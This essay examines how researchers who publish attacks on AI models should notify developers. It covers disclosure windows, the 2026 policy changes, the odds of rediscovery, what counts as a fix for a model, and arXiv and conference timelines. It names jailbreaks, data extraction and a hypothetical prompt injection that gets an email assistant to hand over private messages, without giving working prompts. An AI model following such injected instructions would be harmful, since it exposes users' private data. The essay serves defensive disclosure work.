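# Publishing attacks on AI models and notifying their developers first

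## Attack papers, developers and the idea of notifying first

An attack paper is a research paper that shows how to make an AI model or system fail, leak data or misbehave. Its authors usually want to publish quickly. They post it online as a preprint, often before peer review, and submit it to a conference with a fixed deadline. The developer (security writers mostly say "vendor") is the company or group that makes or runs the affected model, and it would rather hear about the flaw first and have time to respond. People who look for flaws in ordinary software long ago settled on a compromise in which the finder tells the developer privately and then waits, traditionally up to 90 days, before publishing. Machine learning researchers mostly did not adopt this practice.

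The attacks exploit the way models learn statistical patterns from data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define a long list of them. In plain words, the main kinds are:

- Evasion: the attacker alters an input so that a finished model misreads it, for example taking a stop sign for a speed limit sign.
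- Data poisoning: the attacker controls part of the data a model learns from, and so changes what it learns.
- Data extraction: the attacker gets a model to give back pieces of its training data.
- Model stealing: the attacker works out a model's design or its internal parameters, usually by sending it many queries.
- Jailbreaks: a user gets around the restrictions that the developer placed on a model's answers.
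- Prompt injection: the attacker slips instructions into text that an application passes to its model along with the application's own, more trusted instructions.

None of these requires a programming mistake. Existing software security processes handle such mistakes, like a memory error in a machine learning library, well enough, as Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*. Several of them worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which describes itself as the world's oldest coordinator of software vulnerability reports. The group asked what would happen if those processes also had to handle flaws in the models.

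### Private, full and coordinated disclosure

Under private disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells only the developer, who decides whether to tell anyone else. Most bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reports, still require this, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a guide from disclose.io, a project that helps organizations write disclosure policies. The argument for private disclosure is that the fewer people know about a flaw, the fewer can exploit it. It is hard to tell whether this holds in practice because, as CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* acknowledges, flaws that stay secret leave little data.

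The obvious weakness of notifying first is that the developer may do nothing. The security writer Bruce Schneier described how this happened with software companies in his 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. Researchers used to send their findings privately to the companies, which ignored them and sometimes threatened legal action. Researchers then tried announcing that a flaw existed while withholding the details. The companies called such flaws "theoretical" until an attacker exploited one, then rushed out a patch. They started fixing the flaws only when researchers published everything. Schneier argued that a flaw mostly hurts customers, so a company has little reason to spend money on it until publicity makes it embarrassing. The essay contains no figures and argues for one side, but the incentive it describes is real.

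Full disclosure means publishing all the details at once, often with working attack code, and giving the developer little or no warning. According to CERT/CC, besides putting pressure on developers, this benefits customers, who can defend themselves or buy something else, and other researchers, who can reproduce and confirm the finding, which academics also want from a paper.

The objection is just as old. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, called the practice "information anarchy" and argued that everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves and stopped arming attackers, as Schneier (2001) reported in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*. Schneier later conceded that attackers learn of a published flaw at the same time as everyone else, unless they already knew about it, but he denied that secrecy would stop them from finding it on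 their own.

Coordinated disclosure is meant to avoid both failures. The finder tells the developer privately and suggests a publication date. The two sides negotiate, sometimes through a third party such as CERT/CC, and then publish together, typically holding back some technical details. If they can't agree on a date, the finder may publish everything anyway, and most of the finder's leverage comes from that possibility. Schneier thought the threat of publication was almost as good as publication itself, but only as long as finders were prepared to carry it out.

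Many people call a version of notifying first "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* rejects the label as too vague, because a finder can warn the developer, wait a set period and still leave users without a fix. CERT/CC considers coordination the best balance of the competing interests, and governments have come to agree. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which urges software makers to publish a policy for receiving reports and to promise not to pursue researchers who follow it in good faith.

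They are also wary of secrecy, and advise against blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, in which a company repairs a flaw without mentioning it. They endorse waiting for a limited time, but don't assume that a longer wait is safer, since an attacker may discover the same flaw independently and anyone who knows about it could leak it.

### Two research cultures

Security researchers have had decades to work out how to disclose flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) count 30 years of established practice, while Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counts 40 in *Securing AI*. The field now has coordinators such as CERT/CC and a public catalog of known flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which issued its first identifiers in 1999 and had about 140,000 entries by August 2020. A security researcher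 with a new finding usually has somebody to write to and some idea of what happens next.

Machine learning developed differently, although its first attacks did concern software in daily use. In 2003 a report on a bulletin board described a way of getting spam past an email filter called POPFile. The field that followed was largely academic. Spring and colleagues cited a tracker that listed more than 1,900 papers since 2014. The most popular set-up in this literature allowed the attacker to make only small changes to an input, within a mathematical limit. Researchers could analyze that set-up cleanly and learn something about how models behave, but it had little to do with real attackers, who can generally alter all of a file if they can alter any of it and have no reason to respect the limit.

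The two groups meant different things by "threat model". In a machine learning paper, it is an assumption about the attacker that the authors state at the start. Security staff use the term for what they have learned about real attackers, including what those attackers have already done.

Researchers who attacked laboratory models had nobody to warn. If a team trains an image classifier on a public dataset and then breaks it, the team is the developer. It makes sense for the team to post the result and share the code so that others can rerun it. Cattell and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers often put reproducible experiments ahead of secure code. Spring and colleagues called the resulting norm a "zero notification paradigm", in which authors tend to publish without warning anyone who develops or uses the algorithm. Some security researchers also publish flaws in ordinary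 software without warning anyone, but that is not the norm in most security communities.

Even an author who wanted to warn developers might find no clear way to do it. CERT/CC once published a note about models trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can make such models misclassify inputs almost at will. Spring and colleagues tried applying the usual security process to this flaw. Nobody owns gradient descent, and there is no list of the products that rely on it. The academics who found the flaw would wonder why anyone was raising it years after their field had learned of it. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, on the standard severity scale, and Spring and colleagues took this as a sign that the scale did not suit it.

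It was also unclear what a developer would do with the extra time. CSET found that fixes for model flaws are often only partial, and that they can be expensive or make the model perform worse. Retraining may be the only remedy. There is also no clear line between a model that has been exploited and one that has not, so the developer and the finder may disagree about whether a flaw exists. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for a system for reporting AI flaws, still lists this as an obstacle.

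CSET added that attacks on models tended to be brittle, and less disruptive in the world than in the laboratory, because of obstacles such as changing light, noisy data transmission, redundant sensors and the difficulty of getting access. If that is right, publishing immediately does little harm and there is little to gain by waiting. But hardly any of these obstacles apply to a chatbot that anyone can type into.

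### When the models became products

Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends on where people use the system. Spring and colleagues use an example from their co-author Allen Householder, that buildings had no airplane-related vulnerabilities before airplanes were invented. Similarly, stickers on stop signs posed no danger to any machine learning system until cars began to drive themselves. An attack paper can therefore become a vulnerability report, with no change to its text, once a company publicly deploys the kind of model the paper describes.

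Commercial chatbots and assistants put AI models into wide use and gave researchers a company to notify. That company runs the model on its own servers and can change it without asking customers to install anything. The attacks also began to expose real people's information. In 2023, for instance, Google researchers got ChatGPT to leak private training data. Customers are often poorly prepared to protect themselves on the day such a paper comes out, because too many of the organizations that adopt these systems are "oblivious to their vulnerabilities", as Dempsey and Grotto write in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*.

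A developer can sometimes reduce the risk from an attack even when it can't fully fix the flaw. The email security company Proofpoint ran a model that returned so much information with each answer that outsiders could build a copycat of it. Cattell and colleagues report that the company responded by returning less information. This changed the service around the model and required no new training method. A developer with a few weeks' notice might be able to make a similar change, which weakens the argument that delaying publication is pointless when no patch is available.

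Outsiders generally cannot see which version of a commercial model they are using, and once the developer has fixed a flaw, nobody can reproduce it. If an academic author reports the flaw before publishing so that the developer can fix it, other researchers may have no way to check the result by the time the paper appears.

In 2020, Spring and colleagues thought a conflict between the two norms "almost certain", though they would not predict how the two sides would settle it. They imagined somebody discovering a flaw in a widely used product and posting it to arXiv, the preprint server, and the flaw receiving a CVE identifier overnight.

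Notifying a developer first can conflict with a researcher's need to publish quickly. In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student finds a prompt injection on September 1 that makes a company's email assistant hand over private messages. The company doesn't know about the flaw, a conference deadline falls on September 25, and two other groups are working on similar attacks. If the student reports the flaw on September 1 and allows 90 days, the wait ends on November 30. The student can send the paper to confidential reviewers without breaking the wait, but not post the preprint that would show who found the attack first. Posting it in September would expose the assistant's users to a public attack that the company has had no chance to block. But if the student waits, a rival may publish in October without warning anyone, and the student would lose the credit while users would lose most of the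 protection the wait was meant to provide.

Some researchers have notified developers before publishing an attack, and others have not. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), a study of the software that opens model files, the researchers reported every flaw to the maintainers of the affected software and helped them design fixes. They withheld any details that might help an attacker until a date agreed with the maintainers. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports jailbreak tests against live models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The author notified none of the three companies before publishing, on the stated grounds that the tests had found no new technical vulnerability, only ways of framing a request that other papers had already described. The author did leave the exact prompts out of the paper.

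Part of the difference lies in the flaws. Maintainers can repair software that loads files, so the older security routine fits fairly well. A familiar style of jailbreak has no comparable patch, and a warning about it may give the developer little new information. But *ADVERSA* could be checked for novelty only against the public literature. The three companies were better placed to say whether the results on their own models were new to them, and nobody asked them until the paper was out.

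## How long developers get before publication

A notification window begins when a researcher privately reports a flaw to the developer and ends when the researcher publishes it. In that time, the developer has to read the report, reproduce the problem, write and test a fix, and get it to users. If any of these steps stalls, the window can end while users are still exposed.

Many reports stall before the flaw is patched. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been using them to search open-source software for flaws and keeps a running count on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). By November 2, 2026, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. The projects' maintainers, the programmers who look after them, had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 of the flaws, about 12%. Some of the reports were only days old and others may have been false alarms, so the remaining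 88% should not all be counted as failures. Still, finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in software vulnerability research, cites recent work that makes the same argument.

The developer then has to reproduce the flaw. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires a report to include a reproducer, meaning code or a sequence of steps that triggers the problem, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a fix has worked. The kernel's developers do not treat an issue as a security bug if nobody can reproduce it.

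A flaw may need more than one fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has seen patches that were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability, according to its FAQ about its deadlines (Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025). Even a good patch protects only those who have installed it. Security researchers call the time between a patch's release and its installation the "patch gap".

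Publication comes last. It lets outsiders test whether the fix works and decide how urgently to install it.

### Why 90 days

The 90-day deadline is mostly a convention. Project Zero chose it because it seemed ambitious but achievable, and other researchers copied it. The security firm Trail of Bits, for instance, modeled the deadline in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* on Project Zero's.

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let software makers choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Once the team set deadlines, software makers met them for 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws it reported up to July 2025. One company responded 40% faster over seven years. These figures come from the team's own records and lack a comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline, but the change is large enough that deadlines probably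 caused much of it. The Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure program then run by HP, reached the same conclusion from nine years of its own data and cut its deadline from 180 days to 120, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. Microsoft responded to the change by saying that faster is not always better.

None of this shows that 90 days is the right deadline. Companies that nearly always meet a deadline may be able to meet a shorter one, or they may just be working to the date they were given.

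Project Zero has also changed its mind about what the 90 days should cover. In 2020 it published on day 90 regardless of when the patch came out, hoping companies would patch early enough for customers to install the patch by then. Companies didn't speed up much, and they complained that the details came out before most users had the patch. So in 2021 the team began waiting another 30 days for users to install the patch if it came out within the 90 days (Willis, 2021). Willis thought the team might next shorten the periods to 84 and 28 days, partly because a deadline divisible by seven is much less likely to fall on a weekend.

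Project Zero set a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers were already using. It allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in computer processors, but granted extensions like that in only 10 of 2,103 cases.

### The cuts of November 2026

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero replaced these rules with simpler ones. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix existed. The wait drops to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. The new rules remove the extra month for installation and a 14-day grace period for companies that had a patch nearly ready. The team will still treat a flaw differently if attackers are exploiting it, if somebody else has already published it, or if the software maker asks for publication. It may also make a rare exception, as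 it did for Spectre and Meltdown.

The main reason is that AI helps attackers find flaws faster and makes it more likely that several people will find the same one. Attackers can also work out almost immediately what a patch repairs, so withholding the details for another month hides little from them and may give users a false sense of safety. Project Zero's team now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, too many to negotiate over each one.

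The companies that receive most of Project Zero's reports worried above all that an immediate cut to the deadline would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while the companies were still improving their processes. They also pointed out that a tight deadline could lead them to fix Project Zero's bugs before more severe ones that had no deadline, and that a company that could not meet the new date might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing in the cuts over 14 months. This answers the first objection and perhaps the third, but it does little about the second, because companies will still tend to fix bugs with deadlines first.

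Anthropic announced a steeper cut three days later. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a deadline of 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for all others, down from 90 for both. The change applies to reports sent from January 1, 2027. Anthropic argues that the old norms were based on assumptions that no longer hold, namely that people would fix flaws at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug. Anthropic will allow more time where a fix is hard to install, as in critical infrastructure, or requires a change to a shared technical standard.

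The company had not always enforced its old deadline. It still had not published serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

The two policies differ on two points. Anthropic gives developers less time for serious flaws, while Silvanovich argues that severity is a poor guide to timing because it affects how much damage an attacker can do but not whether the attacker will find the flaw. Anthropic also still generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If AI does let attackers work out a flaw directly from its patch, that delay mostly holds back less capable attackers.

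As of July 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* left disclosure deadlines open-ended by default, because OpenAI expected AI to find more complex bugs that could take longer to fix. The Linux kernel's developers instead tell anyone who found a bug with AI to treat it as already public, because several researchers tend to report such bugs at once, often on the same day. The reporter should still keep the reproducer private.

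Project Zero's and Anthropic's policies both cover ordinary software bugs that these teams find in other people's products, not flaws in AI models. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally excludes reports that outsiders send to Anthropic, which fall under a separate policy. So a researcher who successfully attacks Claude or Google's Gemini cannot cite either document as permission to publish after 30 days. But researchers copied the 90-day figure, and they may well copy the 30-day one.

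### The risk of waiting, in numbers

How much a shorter window helps depends on how quickly attackers would find the flaw by themselves. Suppose that they do so at a constant rate r per day. The chance that they still haven't found it after W days is e^(−rW), so the chance that they have it by then is:

1 − e^(−rW)

| Rediscovery rate per day | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
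| 0.016% | 0.5% | 1% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 1% | 26% | 45% | 59% |

The rates of 0.1% and 1% a day are only illustrations. The lowest rate corresponds to an older estimate by RAND, a US research organization, quoted by the security company Flashpoint, that two people had about a 5.7% chance per year of finding the same flaw. At that rate there is hardly any reason to hurry. At 1% a day, attackers are more likely than not to have the flaw before a 90-day window closes.

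Even before AI tools, some estimates of rediscovery were higher than RAND's. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that more than one party had independently discovered 12.7% of them. The share ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android.

More recent evidence is anecdotal but suggests a higher rate of rediscovery. In a mailing-list discussion about disclosure and AI, Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws before the embargo had ended. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, replied that "maybe a third" of the project's valid security bugs were being reported more than once. If all those duplicates arrived within 90 days, which is a guess, the rediscovery rate would be about 0.45% a day.

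However, people who file duplicate reports are trying to get the bugs fixed, while attackers may look for different flaws and often don't use the ones available to them. This is a reason not to put a bug tracker's duplicate rate straight into the formula. *AI finds plenty of security flaws but almost none of them get exploited* (Joos, 2026) described a count by the security firm VulnCheck of 1,061 flaws that people found with AI and that became public in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck could confirm attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, roughly the same share as for flaws in general, though some attacks surely went unnoticed. Attacks that do happen are coming sooner. The median time from disclosure to the first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80 in a year.

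The constant rate is also a simplification. For Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. If attackers follow the same pattern, much of the danger falls in the first 30 days, so cutting the window from 90 days to 30 removes less of it than the table indicates. No window, however short, can stop an attacker who already had the flaw on the day of the report from using it before publication.

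The bigger omission is the effect of publication itself. Suppose a flaw has a rediscovery rate of 0.1% a day and the developer needs 60 days to fix it. With a 90-day window, there is a 6% chance that attackers find the flaw before it is fixed. With a 30-day window, if the fix still takes 60 days, every attacker can read the details for a month before users get the fix. So the shorter window makes users safer only if it makes the developer finish sooner, or if users can protect themselves once they know about the flaw. Project Zero is counting on it to speed up the developer, and has a good record of this, but with 90-day deadlines.

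### What counts as a fix for a model

It can be hard to tell whether a company has fixed even an ordinary bug. Project Zero found this especially awkward with code that companies never ship to users or make public, and it often went back and forth with a company several times over a single report. Under the new policy, the team still tracks fixes, but whether a bug has been fixed no longer affects the publication date. A commercial chatbot is also code that its company neither ships nor makes public, and what counts as a fix is less clear than for an ordinary bug.

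The quickest response to an attack on a model is usually a filter, a separate check on what goes into the model or comes out of it. The developer of a hosted chatbot can change a filter in hours, with no delay while users install a patch. Attackers also have no patch to analyze, though they can keep probing the service. But a filter may block the reported attack and miss a reworded version.

Changing the model's own behavior means retraining, which takes far longer. The developer has to assemble training examples, run the training, and check that the model hasn't become worse at other things. In the CSET brief *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) recount that OpenAI found a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 but decided it was not serious enough to justify retraining, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Developers can now often correct a finished model with a shorter round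 of extra training, but they still have to test the result.

Some flaws have no known full fix. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to protect image classifiers, programs that label pictures, against small alterations that fool them. The winning entry needed additional training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. A defense can also make another attack easier. Training a system to spot hidden tanks, for example, can help an attacker trick it into detecting tanks that are not there.

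A chatbot may answer the same request differently each time, so a fix often lowers an attack's success rate without bringing it to zero. If a jailbreak works on 20% of attempts and a new filter cuts that to 2%, somebody who tries 50 times still has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. Whether that counts as fixed depends on what the attack lets people do and whether the developer would notice the repeated attempts. A developer who says that a jailbreak no longer works should therefore be able to say how often it failed, over how many attempts, and whether anyone tried rewording it.

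Even a perfect fix may not reach every user of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer can release a corrected version but can't recall the copies people already have.

### What the wait is for when a full fix may never come

An author who waits for a fix may never publish, because the fix may never arrive. Meanwhile, attackers may find the flaw before users know about it. If attackers have a 0.1% chance of finding it each day, the chance that they have found it reaches 31% after a year.

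The British government does not disclose flaws in software that is no longer supported or is vulnerable by design, arguing that fixing one flaw in a product with many others has no security benefit. Lohn and Hoffman point out that the same reasoning, applied to machine learning, could leave users unaware of flaws in a very large number of systems. They want flaws disclosed to a model's users as well as the company that makes it, because users can often do something even when the company cannot, such as turning off face unlock on their phones.

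A fixed window is still useful here if its purpose is to limit the damage. Within a few weeks, a developer could restrict what an assistant can read or send, block the specific examples in the paper, start watching for the attack, and prepare a warning for customers.

The author may also need the time to reach other companies, since an attack that works on one model may work on another. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that model developers privately tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them, so that each can test its own models. For ordinary software, Anthropic tries to notify everyone affected when a flaw appears in many projects. But notifying more companies has drawbacks. Project Zero has found that sharing reports under embargo increases the risk of leaks and can slow down patches.

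The length of the wait should also depend on the developer's reply. When a software maker told Project Zero that it would not fix a bug, the team's older practice was to publish the details. The same approach makes sense for a jailbreak that a developer declines to treat as a flaw, because there is no fix to wait for. With Spectre and Meltdown, Project Zero waited while fixes were being developed, even though they were slow to arrive and made computers run slower. A developer that is retraining a model could ask for the same patience if it can give a date.

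Under a 30-day window, the doctoral student who found a flaw in an email assistant on September 1 could publish on October 1, six days after the conference deadline, instead of on November 30. By October 1, the company could probably have stopped the assistant from sending anything without the user's approval. Training the model to ignore planted instructions might take until well after November 30, and might only partly work. So if the company asks for the other 60 days, the student should ask how it would use them.

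## How and when a machine learning paper becomes public

An author who promises a developer 30 or 90 days' notice needs to know when the paper will become public. A preprint can be public on the day its authors upload it. Some conferences keep submissions confidential for months, but at least one large machine learning conference makes them public during review. Authors often post a preprint and also submit the paper to a conference, and the developer's head start ends when the first version becomes public.

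### Posting on arXiv

A paper begins on arXiv as an unfinished draft in the submitter's account. Once submitted, it joins a queue, where automated checks and volunteer moderators assess whether it is proper research in the right subject category, but do not referee it. If nothing holds it up, arXiv publishes it with the next batch. Batches go out at 20:00 US Eastern time from Sunday to Thursday, according to arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions*. A paper that arrives just before 14:00 on a Tuesday is public six hours later, while one that arrives just after 14:00 on a Friday waits about 78 hours, until Monday evening.

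Moderators can also put a paper on hold, which may delay it by several days, according to *Submission Status*. Most papers on security and machine learning still appear within two working days. Some other categories are slower, and a paper filed under Computers and Society can take weeks to appear.

The announcement schedule is automatic, so an author controls the release date only by choosing when to submit. arXiv will not issue a paper's identifier in advance or back-date it. An author who needs more time can remove the paper from the queue before arXiv announces it. According to *Submission Guidelines*, the announcement date then depends on when the author resubmits. arXiv deletes unsubmitted drafts after 14 days, but any edit restarts that count. An author could therefore keep a finished paper ready on arXiv throughout a notification window by editing it at least once every two weeks.

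For example, an author whose 90 days run out on Monday, November 23, 2026 could submit the paper that morning and expect it to appear at 20:00. A hold would delay it, which is awkward if the developer has agreed to publish a warning to customers at the same hour. To avoid this, the two sides can let the developer publish the warning on the agreed date even if the paper is late.

Publishing too early is a worse mistake because it is permanent. Once arXiv has announced a paper, it considers removal requests only if the submitter had no legal right to grant the license. It won't remove a paper because a developer first learned of the attack from the announcement and needs another two weeks for a fix, or because an author has second thoughts.

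Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) called this a stopgap. arXiv had received a record 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, partly because of AI tools. The limit applies to the submitter and not to every author, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. The limit will make little difference to most attack papers. A lone researcher who has a new jailbreak every week may have to wait until the next month to submit some of them, but the limit doesn't require the researcher to tell the developer in the meantime.

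### Public and confidential review

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where review is usually double blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not see each other's names. A conference can still let anyone read a paper while hiding who wrote it.

Authors submit papers to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) through OpenReview, a website that handles submissions and reviews for many conferences. Papers for the 2027 conference were due on September 25, 2026, with reviews planned for November 5 and decisions for December 16. According to ICLR's author guidelines, which still list older dates, reviews are public as soon as they come out, and anyone with an account can join the discussion.

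The guidelines give no separate date for making papers public, and one line mentions releasing submissions after the decisions. But a public discussion makes little sense if the public cannot read the paper, and in past years ICLR submissions appeared online within weeks of the deadline. Researchers who submit an attack paper should assume that anyone can read it by November 5, and perhaps a month earlier.

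OpenReview deletes an ICLR submission if its authors withdraw it before the submission deadline. If they withdraw it later, the paper stays public and ICLR immediately reveals their names. Rejected papers also stay public, with names attached once the decisions are out. In a post on ICLR's submission policies, the conference's chairs argue that authors who ask someone to spend time reviewing a paper should be willing to put their names to it whatever the outcome. This is a reasonable way to discourage careless submissions, but if a developer asks in October for another month, an author who has submitted to ICLR may have no way to delay publication.

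Attack code becomes public with the paper if authors upload it as supplementary material or link to it in the text. At ICLR, authors can instead share code privately after the discussion opens, by posting a link that only the reviewers and area chairs can see. (Area chairs oversee the reviews of a group of papers.) The private link is the better choice for an author whose notification window is still running, although the paper itself may already contain enough to repeat the attack.

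The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) also uses OpenReview but keeps submissions confidential during review, which usually runs from May to September. It then publishes the reviews and author discussions of accepted papers. Under the 2026 rules, it makes a rejected paper public only if its authors opt in within two weeks. In recent years, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the other large general conference in the field, has also kept submissions private until it made its decisions.

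Many attack papers go to security conferences instead. The USENIX Security Symposium reviews papers confidentially in two cycles a year. For the 2027 symposium, accepted papers from the first cycle go online after the January 14, 2027 deadline for final versions. Those from the second cycle go online on August 11, the day the symposium opens.

Confidential review restricts what reviewers can do with a paper, but its authors can still publish it. ICLR, NeurIPS and USENIX all let authors post a preprint under their own names while the anonymous version is under review. NeurIPS allows this so that authors can share their work promptly and have a dated public record of it. It tells reviewers not to search for preprints, and it may treat aggressive advertising of a submission as a violation. USENIX also lets authors give talks and disclose vulnerabilities to vendors or the public during review,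 provided they don't time the publicity to reveal their identities to reviewers. Authors therefore can't cite anonymous review as a reason for not telling a developer about an attack.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, used to be stricter about preprints. From a month before the submission deadline until the decision, authors could not post a version of their paper with their names on it. The ACL abolished this anonymity period in January 2024.

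While the rule lasted, it must have kept some attacks on language models offline for months, and a developer who knew about them could have used the time. Any benefit to developers was accidental, though, and the rule did not require anyone to tell them about an attack. It also allowed preprints posted before the period began, which gave authors a reason to post early.

### A notification window on real calendars

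The table compares dates for two hypothetical authors. One notifies the developer on the day of submission to a conference and posts no preprint. The other notifies the developer on a Tuesday and has a preprint on arXiv by Thursday.

| Route | Developer notified | 30 days end | 90 days end | Paper public | Notice before publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USENIX Security '27, first cycle | Aug 25, 2026 | Sept 24, 2026 | Nov 23, 2026 | After Jan 14, 2027 | More than 142 days |
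| USENIX Security '27, second cycle | Jan 26, 2027 | Feb 25, 2027 | Apr 26, 2027 | Aug 11, 2027 | 197 days |
| ICLR 2027 | Sept 25, 2026 | Oct 25, 2026 | Dec 24, 2026 | By Nov 5, 2026 | 41 days at most |
| Same-week preprint | Aug 25, 2026 | Sept 24, 2026 | Nov 23, 2026 | Aug 27, 2026 | 2 days |

In the first USENIX cycle, the traditional 90 days end ten days before the decisions on December 3 and 52 days before the final papers are due, so the author can give the developer all 90 days without delaying the conference paper. The second cycle leaves more time.

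ICLR's calendar allows 30 days' notice to the developer but not 90. Even if the conference kept papers closed until its decisions on December 16, a developer notified at submission would get only 82 days. To give 90 days' notice before November 5, the author would have had to write to the developer by August 7, seven weeks before the paper was due. This is possible, since researchers often know that an attack works well before they finish the experiments and the writing. But they would have to think about disclosure in the summer, when they may have some results but little of the paper written.

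If the doctoral student who reported the email assistant's flaw on September 1 submits the paper to ICLR, it will become public by November 5, day 65, even without a preprint. That would break a promise to wait 90 days before publishing. The student could keep the promise by choosing a conference with confidential review, or could offer the company a shorter wait at the start.

A preprint posted the same week the developer is notified leaves little time to reproduce the attack. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) treats posting a paper on arXiv as public disclosure, with the same consequences as publishing a software flaw. It cites the security firm Rapid7, which found in 2022 that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. That figure covers only flaws that attackers turned out to want, so it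 is weak evidence about the typical attack paper, but it does show that two days' notice may help little when an attack is useful.

The calendars support the idea that slow, confidential review leaves time to notify the developer, but the author has to use that time. Someone who waits until USENIX accepts the paper on December 3 before telling the developer has only 42 days until January 14, which is enough for a 30-day window but less than half of the traditional one. In the second cycle, waiting for the decision on May 6 leaves 97 days. USENIX also lets authors request an embargo that delays an accepted first-cycle paper until August.

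A preprint deprives the developer of time to respond before publication only if the author posts it early. An author can submit to USENIX on August 25, notify the developer that day and post the preprint on November 23, before the conference has made its decision. The author has less choice with ICLR, because the conference decides when the submission becomes public. But an author who notified the developer early enough can still submit there without breaking a promise to delay publication.

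Slow review can also leave users unaware of a flaw for too long, if the author waits for acceptance before publishing and the paper is rejected. USENIX sends early rejections for its first cycle on October 6 and the remaining decisions on December 3. A paper rejected in the first cycle cannot be submitted to the second, so its author has to start again at another conference. If the developer has decided not to fix the flaw, users may go most of a year without hearing of it. The author can prevent this by giving the developer a fixed publication date and posting the preprint then, whatever the reviewers decide.

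If 30 days becomes the norm, the choice of conference will matter less, because a 30-day window that starts on the submission date ends before either conference announces its decisions. A preprint posted the same week as the submission would still appear within the window, and ICLR papers might too if they become public soon after the deadline. To be sure of giving the developer 30 days before submitting to ICLR 2027, an author had to notify it by August 26.

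### Who reads a confidential submission early

At NeurIPS, a confidential paper goes to its reviewers and area chairs, and more senior organizers can also see it. If someone flags an ethical problem, ethics reviewers read it too. At USENIX, the program committee may bring in external reviewers, and the chairs may share a submission with the chairs of other conferences to check for duplicate submissions. These people read the attack months before the public does, and possibly before the developer does.

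NeurIPS forbids reviewers to discuss a submission with outsiders or use its ideas before it is public. It also forbids them to give the submission to any language model that the conference has not approved. The second rule matters more than usual for an attack paper, because a reviewer who pasted the paper into the chatbot it targets would be sending it to the chatbot's developer.

Some reviewers work for AI developers, so an employee of the company whose model a paper attacks could be assigned to review it before the authors have told the company. The conflict-of-interest rules at USENIX and NeurIPS mostly concern a reviewer's ties to the authors, such as a shared employer or recent joint papers, and do not automatically exclude the company's employees. USENIX does exclude people affiliated with an organization that funds an author's research, which would cover the company if it had paid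 for the work. NeurIPS lets people privately declare other personal conflicts that would seriously compromise the fairness of the review.

Lent and colleagues retell a thought experiment that Kohno and colleagues published in 2023. An industry researcher reviewing an anonymous paper finds that it reveals a severe vulnerability in software the researcher's employer supports. Telling the employer would help protect many users, while keeping quiet would respect the authors' rights in peer review. Kohno and colleagues wrote several such dilemmas, which Lent and colleagues use to encourage researchers to discuss these choices openly before they face one.

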